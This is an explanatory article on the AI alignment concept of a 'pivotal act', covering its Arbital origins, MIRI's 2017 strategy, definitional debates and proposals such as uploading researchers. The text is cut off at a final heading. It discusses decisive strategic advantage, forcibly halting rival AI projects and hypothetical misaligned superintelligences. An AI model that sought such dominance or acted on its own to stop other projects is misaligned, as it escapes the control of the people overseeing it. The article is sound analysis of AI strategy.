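# Pivotal acts in AI alignment, and what the ability to perform one would reveal about the world

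## Why a single decisive act was proposed

In writing about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action that makes the very long-run future much better, usually by preventing anyone from building an AI that nobody can control. In the standard picture, a small group of developers is the first to build a powerful AI and uses it for one limited task that stops any other group from building a catastrophic one. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in the 2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research nonprofit.

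Much of the early writing on the subject appeared on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky pitched around the summer of 2014, according to *Arbital postmortem*. Its makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia, but gave up in 2017. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* estimates that Yudkowsky wrote about 250,000 words for it, mostly about AI. In 2025, the staff of LessWrong, a discussion forum, moved the material there. Many Arbital entries look like encyclopedia articles but give only Yudkowsky's views, with objections in the comments.

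Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. The term has no agreed upper limit, and *Four Phases of AGI* notes that people use it for everything from advanced chatbots to "incomprehensibly superhuman intelligence". An AI at the top of that range, far better than any human at nearly every cognitive task, is called a superintelligence. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* uses the word more broadly, to also cover whether running the AI has good results for the whole world. The difference matters here because an AI that does exactly what its developers intend may do nothing to stop a misaligned AI in another laboratory.

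### The danger that one careful group leaves in place

The "value achievement dilemma" is Arbital's name for the question of how intelligent life from Earth can achieve an acceptable share of the value its future could hold. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that such life has only two stable end states, extinction and superintelligence. If a catastrophe kills everyone and wrecks the ecosphere, new intelligent life probably won't arise on Earth. If a superintelligence appears, it presumably spreads through the universe and lasts, and a sufficiently advanced mind tends to keep the motives it started with. A superintelligence that starts with good motives would therefore keep them, while a misaligned one would forever pursue a worthless goal, such as the stock example of making paperclips.

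The case for a pivotal act assumes much less than this. It starts only from the claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that destroys humanity or permanently ruins most of the value its future could have had.

1. Several groups can build AGI, or will be able to soon after the first one manages it.
2. Aligning an AGI is hard and takes time. The developers need extra code and extra testing, and they cannot do everything the fastest way.
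3. One group's care does not make the others careful. If the first AGI is safe and its owners simply run it, every other project carries on as before.
4. So the danger lasts until something stops the least careful group that is able to build an AGI. MIRI's name for this stretch is the acute risk period, the time during which some group could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it.
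5. Humanity therefore needs something that ends the acute risk period before the least careful group finishes its work.

Difficulty and rivalry make each other worse. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, written when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, argues that a team willing to use imperfect rules of thumb will reach AGI before one that insists on a full theory of safety. So even a careful group that gets there first should expect a careless one close behind.

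Imagining a world without rival AI projects can show how much of the problem comes from them. In *Coordinative AI development hypothetical*, Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) asked what the ideal research path would be if an effective world government monitored every computer, or if rogue projects were for some other reason not a problem. Alignment would still be hard in that world, but nobody would have to hurry, and the exercise was partly meant to expose the shortcuts people take under time pressure. A pivotal act is an attempt to bring the actual world closer to that hypothetical.

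Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses a deck of cards to argue that ordinary progress, with companies selling useful and harmless AI products, would not do the same. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and most of the other cards are lesser AIs such as voice assistants and chess programs. Dealing a harmless card leaves the aces in the deck, and the dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it permanently. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 per cent would also count as pivotal, though the dealing would continue after it.

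None of this yet shows that one developer has to act alone, since a treaty with inspectors would be enough if it worked. But Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that governments would not prepare for AI or coordinate around it competently, and he expected very little time. How much time there would be depends on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI, which is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In a debate that MIRI published, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff. He held that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already AGI technology in essence, and that decades of added computing power would raise its impact gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky argued that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that it would probably arrive as a surprise, and that it would then very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

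Suppose one developer is six months ahead of the next. If takeoff is slow, that lead gives it a somewhat better product. If takeoff is fast, the lead may give it a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) calls the prediction that the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI gains such superiority the "dominance doctrine". A fast takeoff also means that the second developer has a world-destroying machine six months later. The assumption of a fast takeoff therefore supports both the claim that a single decisive act is possible and the claim that it is urgent, and both claims are much weaker without it.

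### A limited task in place of a governing AI

Yudkowsky earlier hoped for an AI that would make a separate pivotal act unnecessary. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described an AI whose goal would be to act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagined a beneficial superintelligence that sets the world up to run by better rules, fades into the background, and vanishes once nobody needs it. If such an AI worked, it would also deal with rival projects.

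Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, which Yudkowsky last edited in December 2015, describes an autonomous AGI as an AI that neither requires nor accepts further direction, and as the hardest possible class to build well. Bostrom calls this type a "Sovereign". Its makers would have to give it something close to a complete account of what is good, and it would have to work the first time because they could not correct the account afterwards.

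A Task AGI (Bostrom's "Genie") is a general AI built to carry out limited, specified tasks rather than run the world by its own judgment. The AI should be able to finish each task using a bounded amount of resources in some region of space and time, and extra work should not keep making the result count as better. The running example in Yudkowsky (2016), *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, is an AI that paints all cars pink without going on to paint every part of the universe within its reach.

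Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a task-directed AI might be easier to align than an autonomous one. The AI can stop and ask its users when an order is ambiguous, provided it notices the ambiguity. Developers can limit its abilities to what the task requires, whereas an autonomous AI would presumably improve itself without limit. The goal also has a shorter description. Explaining to a machine that it should cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but perhaps simpler than explaining everything humans value. The hoped-for gain was modest. Arbital describes it as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

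The drawback of a Task AGI is moral hazard, the temptation for whoever controls the AI to do things with it that the rest of humanity would regard as bad. Arbital's example is declaring oneself God-Emperor. The temptation lasts as long as a Task AGI is in use, whereas with an autonomous AI it comes mainly during development, because nobody controls the AI afterwards.

In the comments on the same entry, Christiano doubted that the bargain was a good one. He proposed modifying any safe Task AGI so that, at most of the points where it would consult a human, it predicts the human's answer and acts on that, with a real consultation every so often. The modified machine should fail catastrophically only if the original design does or if it predicts badly. The bad predictions he had in mind seemed harmless to him, since a machine able to carry out orders would surely foresee that its user does not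 want to die. The unmodified Task AGI has to wait for people at every medium-term or long-term decision, which he thought would put it at a large disadvantage against competitors.

Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming most of the solution, a design that kills nobody unless it makes a factual mistake. He said a cautious AI could make a burrito without predicting what humanity would think of the long-term effects of AI-made burritos. He thought it more likely than not that an autonomous AI is much harder to build. But he also allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything one specifies. Going from a limited task to the autonomous version would then add only one per cent to the difficulty, and choosing a limited task would hardly help. Both men were arguing from intuition about machines that did not exist, and they did not reach agreement in the exchange.

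A task can also be too small. According to Arbital, any alternative to solving the full alignment problem must be easier or safer than the easiest aligned AI that would suffice, and its success must open a clear path to victory. An AI that only produces machine-checked proofs of chosen theorems might meet the first condition, but it fails the second unless someone can name theorems whose proof would save the world. Researchers therefore looked for a task narrow enough that an AI could be aligned to do it, and large enough to end the acute risk period.

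### MIRI's strategy of 2017

MIRI (2017) connected these ideas in a fundraising post that December. It started from a good long-run future, asked what most likely came just before it, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do now.

In MIRI's view, a good future requires a stable period in which people can work out what a good future is. MIRI expected anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision to make catastrophic mistakes, so the decisive act is meant to buy time and leave the large questions open. The stable period requires an end to the acute risk period, which in turn requires a technology strong enough to end it. MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was for a Task AGI to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering jobs. So somebody must first build a "minimal aligned AGI" with just the capabilities needed for those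 jobs.

That requires a well-run project to be far enough ahead to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers to understand in detail which problems each part of their system is working on. MIRI did not think most approaches to AGI could be aligned after the fact without delays of several years, so the step to take now was to steer research toward designs that people can understand. Its criteria for a well-run project included strong security, closed research, trustworthy command and a high priority on alignment work, and it believed that no existing project met them all. Yudkowsky covered these criteria at greater length in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 but did not release until May 2022.

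Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected two misreadings of the post in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*. Some readers thought the chain was MIRI's own plan to build an AGI, but it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well. Others read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned". Bensinger explained that developers should work extremely hard on safety and also keep the system's capabilities low, because each added capability is another thing to align and another point of failure.

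With the first correction, the chain only identifies the most plausible story among those with happy endings. It gives no probability that any of them will happen. MIRI added in a footnote that other paths, though less likely, still deserved some of the world's resources. When asked for the promised details, Bensinger replied that some of the topics were sensitive, and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to put its thoughts into words it felt comfortable publishing. A reader later asked what the other paths were, and which technologies besides AGI might end the acute risk period.

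### The conversations of 2021 and the disputes of 2022

In September 2021 MIRI researchers began a series of long text chats with people from other AI safety and forecasting groups. MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) records that the last of them came out at the end of that month. Pivotal acts came up in the first conversation, between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

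By then Yudkowsky, the main advocate of the limited task, was much more pessimistic. He told Ngo that every pivotal act that looked workable to him needed a powerful non-human process that searches through possible futures and picks out the high-scoring ones, and that such a process is very dangerous by default. The Arbital entries had treated a limited task as the easier option, but even the smallest sufficient task now seemed to him nearly as hard to do safely as anything else. Ngo doubted that this way of thinking predicted much about real systems. He expected narrow AI to outdo humans in many kinds of scientific research, and was optimistic about training AIs on bounded tasks with human feedback.

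The argument over who should act began on 19 April 2022, when Andrew Critch reported in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that dozens of people had made the case to him for forcibly shutting down rival projects, and that at least a dozen of them were not joking. Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects probably would cause it eventually if the world let them run. But he denied that the first developer had to stop the others itself, since it could show outsiders what its systems can do and win their help with regulation. That June, after Yudkowsky had restated his position in a long list of dangers called "AGI Ruin", Critch proposed in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that many institutions bring about the change piece by piece. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because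 it was vaguer. Meanwhile, MIRI was reconsidering its strategy. It scaled back its ambitions in alignment research, and by the time of *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) it was hiring for communications and technical governance.

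## What counts as a pivotal act

The people who argued about pivotal acts in 2022 did not all use the term in the same way. Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Because no one can check an outcome that distant, people more often quote the explanation that follows the definition, which describes pivotal acts as good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". A win here means a future that keeps most of its potential value.

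### From any decisive event to the good ones

Yudkowsky's original 2015 entry did not require the difference to be positive. Under its definition, both building and preventing an AI that would take over the universe and fill it with paperclips were pivotal. A brain scan detailed enough to reveal the brain's algorithms was also pivotal if it quickly led to a misaligned AI built on them.

Rob Bensinger changed this on 16 November 2021, the day after the first of the MIRI conversations appeared on LessWrong. He edited the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement, because the double meaning made ordinary questions hard to answer. For example, how hard pivotal acts tend to be depends heavily on whether the term includes ways of destroying the world, which Bensinger thought were far easier than ways of saving it. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good events, but Bensinger rarely saw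 anyone use it. The entry now calls the bad events "existential catastrophes" and uses "astronomically significant events" for both kinds.

The revised text describes the change as a shift in how AI alignment researchers talk. In 2022, one irritated reader guessed that these researchers were about half a dozen people in MIRI's office. Bensinger based his explanation on conversations he had seen, in which "pivotal" usually described acts that end the acute risk period.

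The edit also dropped the part of the old explanation that let an event count as pivotal merely for changing the conditions that determine who wins or loses later. But Bensinger kept an example that seems to depend on that part, and the example later decided an argument about what the term means. In it, an AI uploads fifty human researchers, copying their minds into software, and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. According to the entry, this saves nobody, because the researchers still have to solve alignment and might fail, though their chances are much better than before.

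### Why the term is guarded

"Pivotal act" is a guarded term, meaning that its users deliberately keep its definition narrow because people will be tempted to stretch it. Yudkowsky asked readers to consider it seriously rude to stretch such a term. One irritated reader objected that a writer can't make up a rule of manners just by announcing it.

Yudkowsky guarded this term because of a concern about research funding. Suppose a funder who worries about AI wiping out humanity starts offering grants for "AI safety". Applicants will be tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, perhaps on robotic vehicles and unemployment among truckers, or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. If the funder asks what this has to do with extinction, the applicant can reply that unemployment could slow economic growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other,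 and this hostility would make an AI arms race harder to prevent.

Every step in that chain might happen. Yudkowsky's test is to look for a step where the proposal becomes one of many inputs into a large pool of good things. Truckers' jobs are one of many influences on growth, and growth is one of many influences on whether countries trust each other. The effect on the long-run future may be above zero, but it is very small. The uploaded researchers pass the test because they would be the only uploads in existence, so their work would not be one small contribution among many.

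With no such test, almost anything qualifies. Google Maps would qualify because it could help alignment researchers drive to work faster, and a rock would qualify because someone could use it to smash the casing of a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected people to make such arguments because the important problems are frightening. A researcher who tries to design a self-modifying machine with provably stable goals may make no progress, but can certainly finish the paper on truckers. Yudkowsky granted that the hard problem might be too hard, but thought the researcher should then look for the next most important problem that someone can solve. He saw no reason to think it would be the one about truckers.

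The test is better at exposing weak arguments than at ranking good actions, because an input into a large pool can still be the best use of a particular grant. Yudkowsky more or less conceded this when he wrote that sorting things into pivotal and non-pivotal would be unnecessary "if we could put solid numbers on the impact of each intervention". Nobody knows how to calculate those numbers, so the concept serves as a substitute for them.

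### How large a change is large enough

The only numbers attached to the definition come from the deck of cards, in which the red aces are good superintelligences and the black aces catastrophic ones. If the deck is well shuffled and holds R red aces and B black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is

P(win) = R / (R + B)

The other cards do not appear in the formula. Adding chess programs to the deck or dealing one per cent more slowly will change when the first ace appears, but not its likely colour. With one red ace and nine black ones, the chance of a win is 10 per cent. A card that turns eight of the black aces red raises it to 90 per cent, and Yudkowsky counted that card as pivotal. He considered a card that raises the chance from 50 to 51 per cent highly desirable but not pivotal, because it leaves the game essentially the same. He also described a Joker after which no ace,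 red or black, can ever appear. It would matter enormously a billion years later, but he added that it would not necessarily be good.

Under this test, an act is pivotal if the probability of a win with it, q, is much larger than the probability without it, p. In Yudkowsky's examples, a gain of 80 percentage points is enough and a gain of one point is not, but the examples don't settle the cases in between. They also don't settle whether to measure the gain in percentage points or in odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A change can be small in percentage points but large in odds.

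| Chance of a win, before and after | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 80 | 81 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 1.04 |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 9 |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 11 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9 | 10 |

The last row matters to anyone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky had become by 2021. If success has a one-in-a-thousand chance, an act that makes it ten times as likely adds only 0.9 percentage points, less than the card he excluded. Percentage points are the right measure for someone who wants the largest expected benefit, because each added point is worth the same whatever the starting probability. But this argument gives no reason to set the threshold at any particular number, such as five points or twenty.

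A sharp line between pivotal and non-pivotal acts causes trouble when gains are small and numerous. Suppose the chance of a win is 50 per cent and each of twenty measures raises it by two points. None is pivotal alone, but if the gains add up, together they raise the chance to 90 per cent, which is half the effect of the card that Yudkowsky called pivotal. If the gains overlap, so that each measure instead removes 4 per cent of the remaining risk, the risk falls from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 0.96²⁰, or about 22 per cent, a gain of about 28 points. In either case, a funder who considers each measure separately and backs only pivotal ones will reject all twenty and lose the whole gain.

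A defender of the test could answer that funders can't reliably pick out twenty real gains of two points from hundreds of proposals that claim to be worth that much, many with arguments like the one about the truckers. When estimates are this poor, an error of a few points can hide a gain of two but not a gain of eighty. That is a good reason to demand large effects when the evidence is bad, but a small gain still has value when there is good evidence for it. One could also treat the twenty measures as a single programme and call the programme pivotal, but then whether something counts as pivotal depends on how one divides up what people do.

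### Events that fall short, and two borderline cases

Arbital's examples of events that fall short of being pivotal include curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market. They also include robotic cars malfunctioning all at once and deliberately running over pedestrians, after which humanity buries its dead and moves on. These events do very different amounts of good and harm, but after each of them the same groups are still building AGI, and alignment is no closer to being solved.

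The list includes human intelligence enhancement at several strengths. A very expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points, and does not work reliably for people who are already very smart, is not a pivotal act. Enhancement that makes the best enhanced people qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced people is a potential pivotal act. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of at least IQ 120 is borderline. Yudkowsky did not explain why. He may have thought that alignment research depends on the few most able people, whom the therapy would not make smarter, but that a far more capable public might still handle AI better.

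The other borderline case is a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies. Such a government could hold off uncontrolled AI for as long as it lasted and its monitoring worked. Many critics of pivotal acts would prefer regulation, and strong enough regulation would nearly qualify as a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky listed proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, alongside curing cancer as an event that would not resolve the alignment problem, and it has since happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of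 the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that separate checks of all 175,187 files, including one with a second, independently written proof checker, found no errors.

Yudkowsky's classification holds up, because proving the Riemann hypothesis neither aligns an AI nor stops anyone from building a dangerous one. Yet he treated the proof as alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that for three decades people had named this theorem in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expected the methods behind the proof to generalise to anything whose results a machine can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the event to a private company announcing a million tons of 15 per cent enriched uranium. Weapons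 need about 90 per cent, so the stockpile cannot kill anyone yet, but the same production line may soon reach that level.

The two judgements are compatible because one is about the achievement and the other is about the capability it displays. The theorem itself is harmless, but the existence of a machine that can prove it is evidence that a development that decides humanity's long-term future may be closer than people thought. By Yudkowsky's account, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035 one week before it arrived. Learning that such a development is close does not change whether its outcome will be good or bad, so the display of capability is not a pivotal act either. If Yudkowsky is right about the methods, they also make further developments arrive sooner.

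A laboratory can also have the ability to perform a pivotal act without performing one. If its AI could end the acute risk period but the laboratory uses it to sell software instead, it has not performed a pivotal act, no matter how much an observer could learn about the state of the world from the laboratory's ability to perform one.

### Delay, and whether a pivotal act must buy time

Raemon (2022), who helps run LessWrong, complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people were using the term for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades, which was just the kind of stretching the Arbital entry was meant to prevent. He had only started hearing the term in 2020. It spread quickly once the MIRI conversations came out, and he thought most people had picked up its meaning from context without reading the entry.

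That is wrong by the formula for the deck, because slowing the dealing doesn't change the chance that the first ace is red unless somebody uses the delay to turn black aces red. A commenter on Raemon's post made the same point about AGI. If a second plan is sure to produce a win provided that humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then a six-year delay is enough, and it can be a pivotal act when paired with that plan. The commenter preferred acts that allow a delay of any length, because people are often wrong when they assume that something very novel will be ready within a set number of years. Raemon replied that the people he had in mind had no second plan. When he pointed this out to them in person, they seemed not to have realized that they needed one.

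A pivotal act does not always have to buy plenty of time. In the title of an October 2024 LessWrong post, Thomas Cederborg warned that ending every rival project may gain little time. He had first called the post *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, but changed the title after the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another reader, Martin Randall, replied that Arbital counts uploading researchers as pivotal even though the uploaded researchers might fail, so an act can qualify without guaranteeing ample time. Wentworth marked his agreement with Randall's reply.

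Randall asked Cederborg to keep the original title, but Cederborg changed it because "pivotal act" implied that launching the limited AI in his scenario was a good idea overall, and he had not meant to take a position on that. In the scenario, the limited AI shuts down every competing project, and whoever controls it must then quickly choose the goal of a permanent successor. The pressure to hurry is internal, since no competitors are left. If they choose badly and the successor works exactly as designed, the result could be worse than extinction.

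He described a second scenario to show that the old title could still be true of something. Dave launches an AI that stops all unauthorised projects, at a time when one of them would almost certainly have killed everyone. People still have to settle the successor's goal in a hurry. Most of the candidate goals are fine, but one has an unnoticed flaw that would lead humanity to live very pleasantly while gradually choosing to die out over a few dozen generations. Dave's act meets the definition because it raises the chance of survival from almost nothing to something high, but people still have very little time to find the flaw.

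Randall and Cederborg are right about the wording of the definition, which requires a win or a much better chance of one and does not mention time. Acts usually improve the chance by gaining time, which is probably why careful readers treat time as part of the meaning. Another commenter added that nobody may be able to tell in advance whether an act would be pivotal. This applies to every example, because the definition concerns effects over a billion years, which the person deciding can only forecast.

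### Anything that ends the danger, or one dramatic move

A wider disagreement appeared in February 2022, in a thread Bensinger opened for questions about the MIRI conversations. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, said he expected the danger to end after researchers found a way to build AI systems so that aligning them took few resources compared with making them capable. Developers would adopt it, and regulation would deal with any who didn't.

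Shah expected Yudkowsky to reply that this would be a pivotal act, but one that relied on alignment requiring magically few resources, which nobody will achieve in time. They could then argue about how few resources alignment is likely to require and whether people would behave sensibly. But Shah kept meeting people who had absorbed Yudkowsky's outlook and answered differently. They looked in Shah's plan for a discrete, powerful move that flips the gameboard, found none, and concluded that under his plan everyone dies. One participant who considered himself heavily influenced by Yudkowsky objected that he did not reason this way, and Shah accepted that not everyone did.

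Shah thought the concept of a "pivotal act" was strategically important if it means whatever ends the acute risk period. He was not very interested in the concept if it means a discrete action that drastically changes the strategic situation, though he allowed that it could still be used to gauge how intelligent an AI must be before its safety really matters.

The claim that humanity needs a pivotal act is stronger on the narrow reading than on the broad one. On the broad reading, it follows almost directly from the premises about rival projects, because if the danger lasts until something ends it, then something has to end it. On the narrow reading, it is a bold prediction that no accumulation of ordinary measures will be enough. Establishing the broad claim is therefore not enough to justify planning for a pivotal act in the narrow sense. Critch explicitly adopted the narrow reading in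 *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, where a pivotal act is a single, large, world-changing act, so he needed another name for reaching the same outcome through many institutions.

### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wanted people to stop using the term. In the comments on Raemon's post, he argued that it divides possible actions into pivotal and non-pivotal when no such division exists, and that it pushes people toward heroic plans. He wrote that people mostly don't make complex systems safe through heroic changes. He called the concept a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. He also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

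Bensinger replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a wonderful future without major deliberate actions along the way. He thought Kulveit's objections were too general. Even if complex problems seldom have dramatic solutions, he argued, that rule doesn't show whether this problem is an exception, and if it is, people who rely on the rule will die. He also considered the lack of past examples weak evidence, since AGI is new and the outcome depends on how it works and how engineers build it. He thought the tidy problem only seemed harder because its difficulty was easier to see, and that vague plans feel more hopeful because people can make them without facing trade-offs.

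Kulveit answered that he had never denied heroism can matter. A special forces team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the plant. But nuclear plants are safe mostly because many layers of defence keep one failure from spreading, and he expected the same of AI. He preferred to think about forces that influence developers. As systems become more powerful, developers may want parts of alignment anyway, because aligned systems perform better, though he did not claim that this incentive would be strong enough. AI development could then become safer without any event that looked important at the time.

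He also thought the habit spreads. Someone who has divided acts into pivotal and non-pivotal goes on to divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't, and then to divide research tools by which kind of system they help with. After a few rounds, they have replaced most matters of degree with categories.

Which of them is right depends partly on how many groups can build a dangerous AI. If ten groups can, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of destroying the world, humanity's chance of survival is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Making one group safe raises it to 13 per cent and making five safe raises it to 33 per cent, so even partial progress helps. With a hundred such groups, making fifty safe leaves a survival chance of only about one in 70,000, and making ninety safe raises it only to 11 per cent. Almost all of the benefit comes from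 making the last ten safe, so in this case the sharp break that Kulveit blamed on the concept comes from the situation itself.

His steering forces would avoid this difficulty if they acted on everyone. An incentive that cut the risk posed by each of the hundred groups from 20 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the chance of survival to 37 per cent without any single decisive event. These calculations all assume that a safe AI gives no protection against an unsafe one, which is disputed.

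Raemon did not necessarily disagree with Kulveit, and described himself as confused about AI strategy. He thought that people who dislike the concept should stop using it rather than redefine it. He wanted to keep the demand that plans add up to an end of the acute risk period, because many plans sound helpful but would not end it even if people carried out all of them. Kulveit agreed that it is worth asking of any plan where the safe end is supposed to be, but he still disagreed with the assumption that many small changes generally fail to add up to a large one.

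### Pivotal acts and decisive strategic advantage

Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complained that many people hear "pivotal act" and think of a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI. That confuses the act with a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority over all rivals, however its holder uses it. A government could use that advantage to enrich its friends and leave the danger from AI unchanged. A misaligned superintelligence that had it would use it to cause an existential catastrophe.

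A pivotal act can also leave nobody in charge. Mayer's example involves all-knowing machine learning researchers and no single control structure. In Shah's story, the people who discovered a cheap way to align AI could publish it, which would end the acute risk period without giving them power over anyone.

Stopping all other AI projects without their consent requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage, at least until the act is complete. Many of the best-known proposals for pivotal acts are of this kind. Since Bensinger's edit, the term has also carried the assumption that things turn out well. Calling such a plan a pivotal act therefore assumes that the planners will use their advantage as they promised, which critics doubt.

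## The acts that have been proposed

Published proposals for pivotal acts are of two broad kinds. Some would produce more or better thinking about alignment before a careless group builds a superintelligence, and others would stop that group from building it. Nobody has published a detailed plan for either. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that every pivotal act he knew of lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can publicly propose without scandal. He has also referred to "the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see" without revealing what it is. The public examples are therefore mostly illustrations, and a flaw in one may not apply to the act its proposer really favours. One commenter in the 2022 debate accepted this but added that outsiders must allow that the secret plans may not work either.

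### Uploading researchers

The example that Arbital works out most fully is the one in which an AI uploads fifty researchers. The AI can design and build molecular machinery, but its makers have restricted it from modelling human minds in much detail, which should make it harder for the AI to manipulate them. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI must work out how to do this without simulating whole human brains as test cases. At 10,000 times normal speed, each of the fifty uploads lives through 10,000 days for every day outside:

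10,000 / 365.25 ≈ 27.4 years per researcher per day

50 × 27.4 ≈ 1,370 researcher-years per day

At that rate, a decade of work takes under nine hours and a century takes less than four days. Another version has trustworthy people think for a thousand years, which would take 36.5 days. Half a million ordinary researchers would also produce 1,370 researcher-years a day, but they could not start the later steps of a long argument until somebody had finished the earlier ones. The hope described on Arbital depends more on this long, unhurried sequence of work than on the total hours.

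The calculation treats research as pure thought, however. Much alignment research consists of training neural networks and seeing what they do, and a training run that takes one day outside would keep the uploads waiting for 27 years. If a share w of the work has to happen at ordinary speed, the overall speed-up is

1 / (w + (1 − w)/10,000)

If w is 1 per cent, the researchers work about 99 times faster, and if it is 10 per cent, only about 10 times faster. A developer with a six-month lead would then gain roughly fifty years of progress in the first case and five in the second, compared with 5,000 years if the work required only thinking. Fifty years might well be enough, but five is much less impressive given the enormous amount of engineering involved.

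Uploading by itself doesn't stop other projects. It works if the uploaded researchers solve alignment and somebody uses the solution before a rival finishes. Bensinger suggested a version in which thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers would also monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He hoped this would be more targeted than destroying property on a large scale. It would hold off the danger for as long as the copies kept watching and could still intervene.

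The standard objection is that stronger AIs will probably exist by the time anybody can upload researchers. A computer able to run fifty people at 10,000 times normal speed could run half a million human-level minds at normal speed, and AI could do at least as much with the same machine. One reply is that a limited AI could build the fast computers specially for the uploads, in which case neuroscience is the harder part. Another commenter thought an AI could build a scanning system that people would test first on tissue from outside the brain and on very small brains, then on increasingly complex animals, and finally on humans. These tests would at least reveal many errors before anyone's mind depended on the system.

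The technology is far away. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and simulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram. Progress also creates a risk that somebody will use a detailed scan to build a misaligned AI.

### Enhanced people and automated researchers

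Strong intelligence enhancement is the only potential pivotal act that Arbital lists without assigning it to an AI. Geneticists or neuroscientists could in principle achieve it without one. Much like uploading, it would reduce the danger by putting better minds to work on alignment, and perhaps on persuading governments too.

The weakness of human intelligence enhancement is that it is slow. A method that works on embryos needs about twenty years to produce an adult researcher. Yudkowsky expected five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading group gaining that ability. Embryo enhancement therefore helps only if it starts decades before AGI or if something else holds the other projects back while the children grow up. A treatment for adults would be quicker, but it would have to improve a brain that has already developed, and no treatment available in 2026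 comes near the strength that Arbital requires. A powerful AI might speed up the process, and Arbital counts nanotechnology as potentially pivotal if it gives the operators a direct route to enhancement.

Having an AI do the alignment research avoids both the neuroscience and the wait for children to grow up. It is also the proposal closest to what laboratories already do. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, found in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs. In mathematics, 25 per cent of new preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April, and 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

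These figures show that AI does real research work, but not that it can do this job. No program can check whether a proposed alignment method will keep working on an AI far more capable than any that exists, the way a computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line. People would have to judge the method themselves or trust the AI that produced it. Uploaded researchers would at least be people their colleagues already knew and trusted, if the copying preserved their characters, but an AI doing the research is the kind of system whose trustworthiness the research is supposed to establish.

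The same agents can also speed up research that makes AI more capable, so the gain for safety depends on how laboratories divide their effort between the two. Automated research can end the danger without force only if it produces an alignment method cheap enough for every developer to adopt, as in Rohin Shah's account. Otherwise, a laboratory with a well-aligned AI must still find a way to deal with its rivals.

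### Nanotechnology as a means

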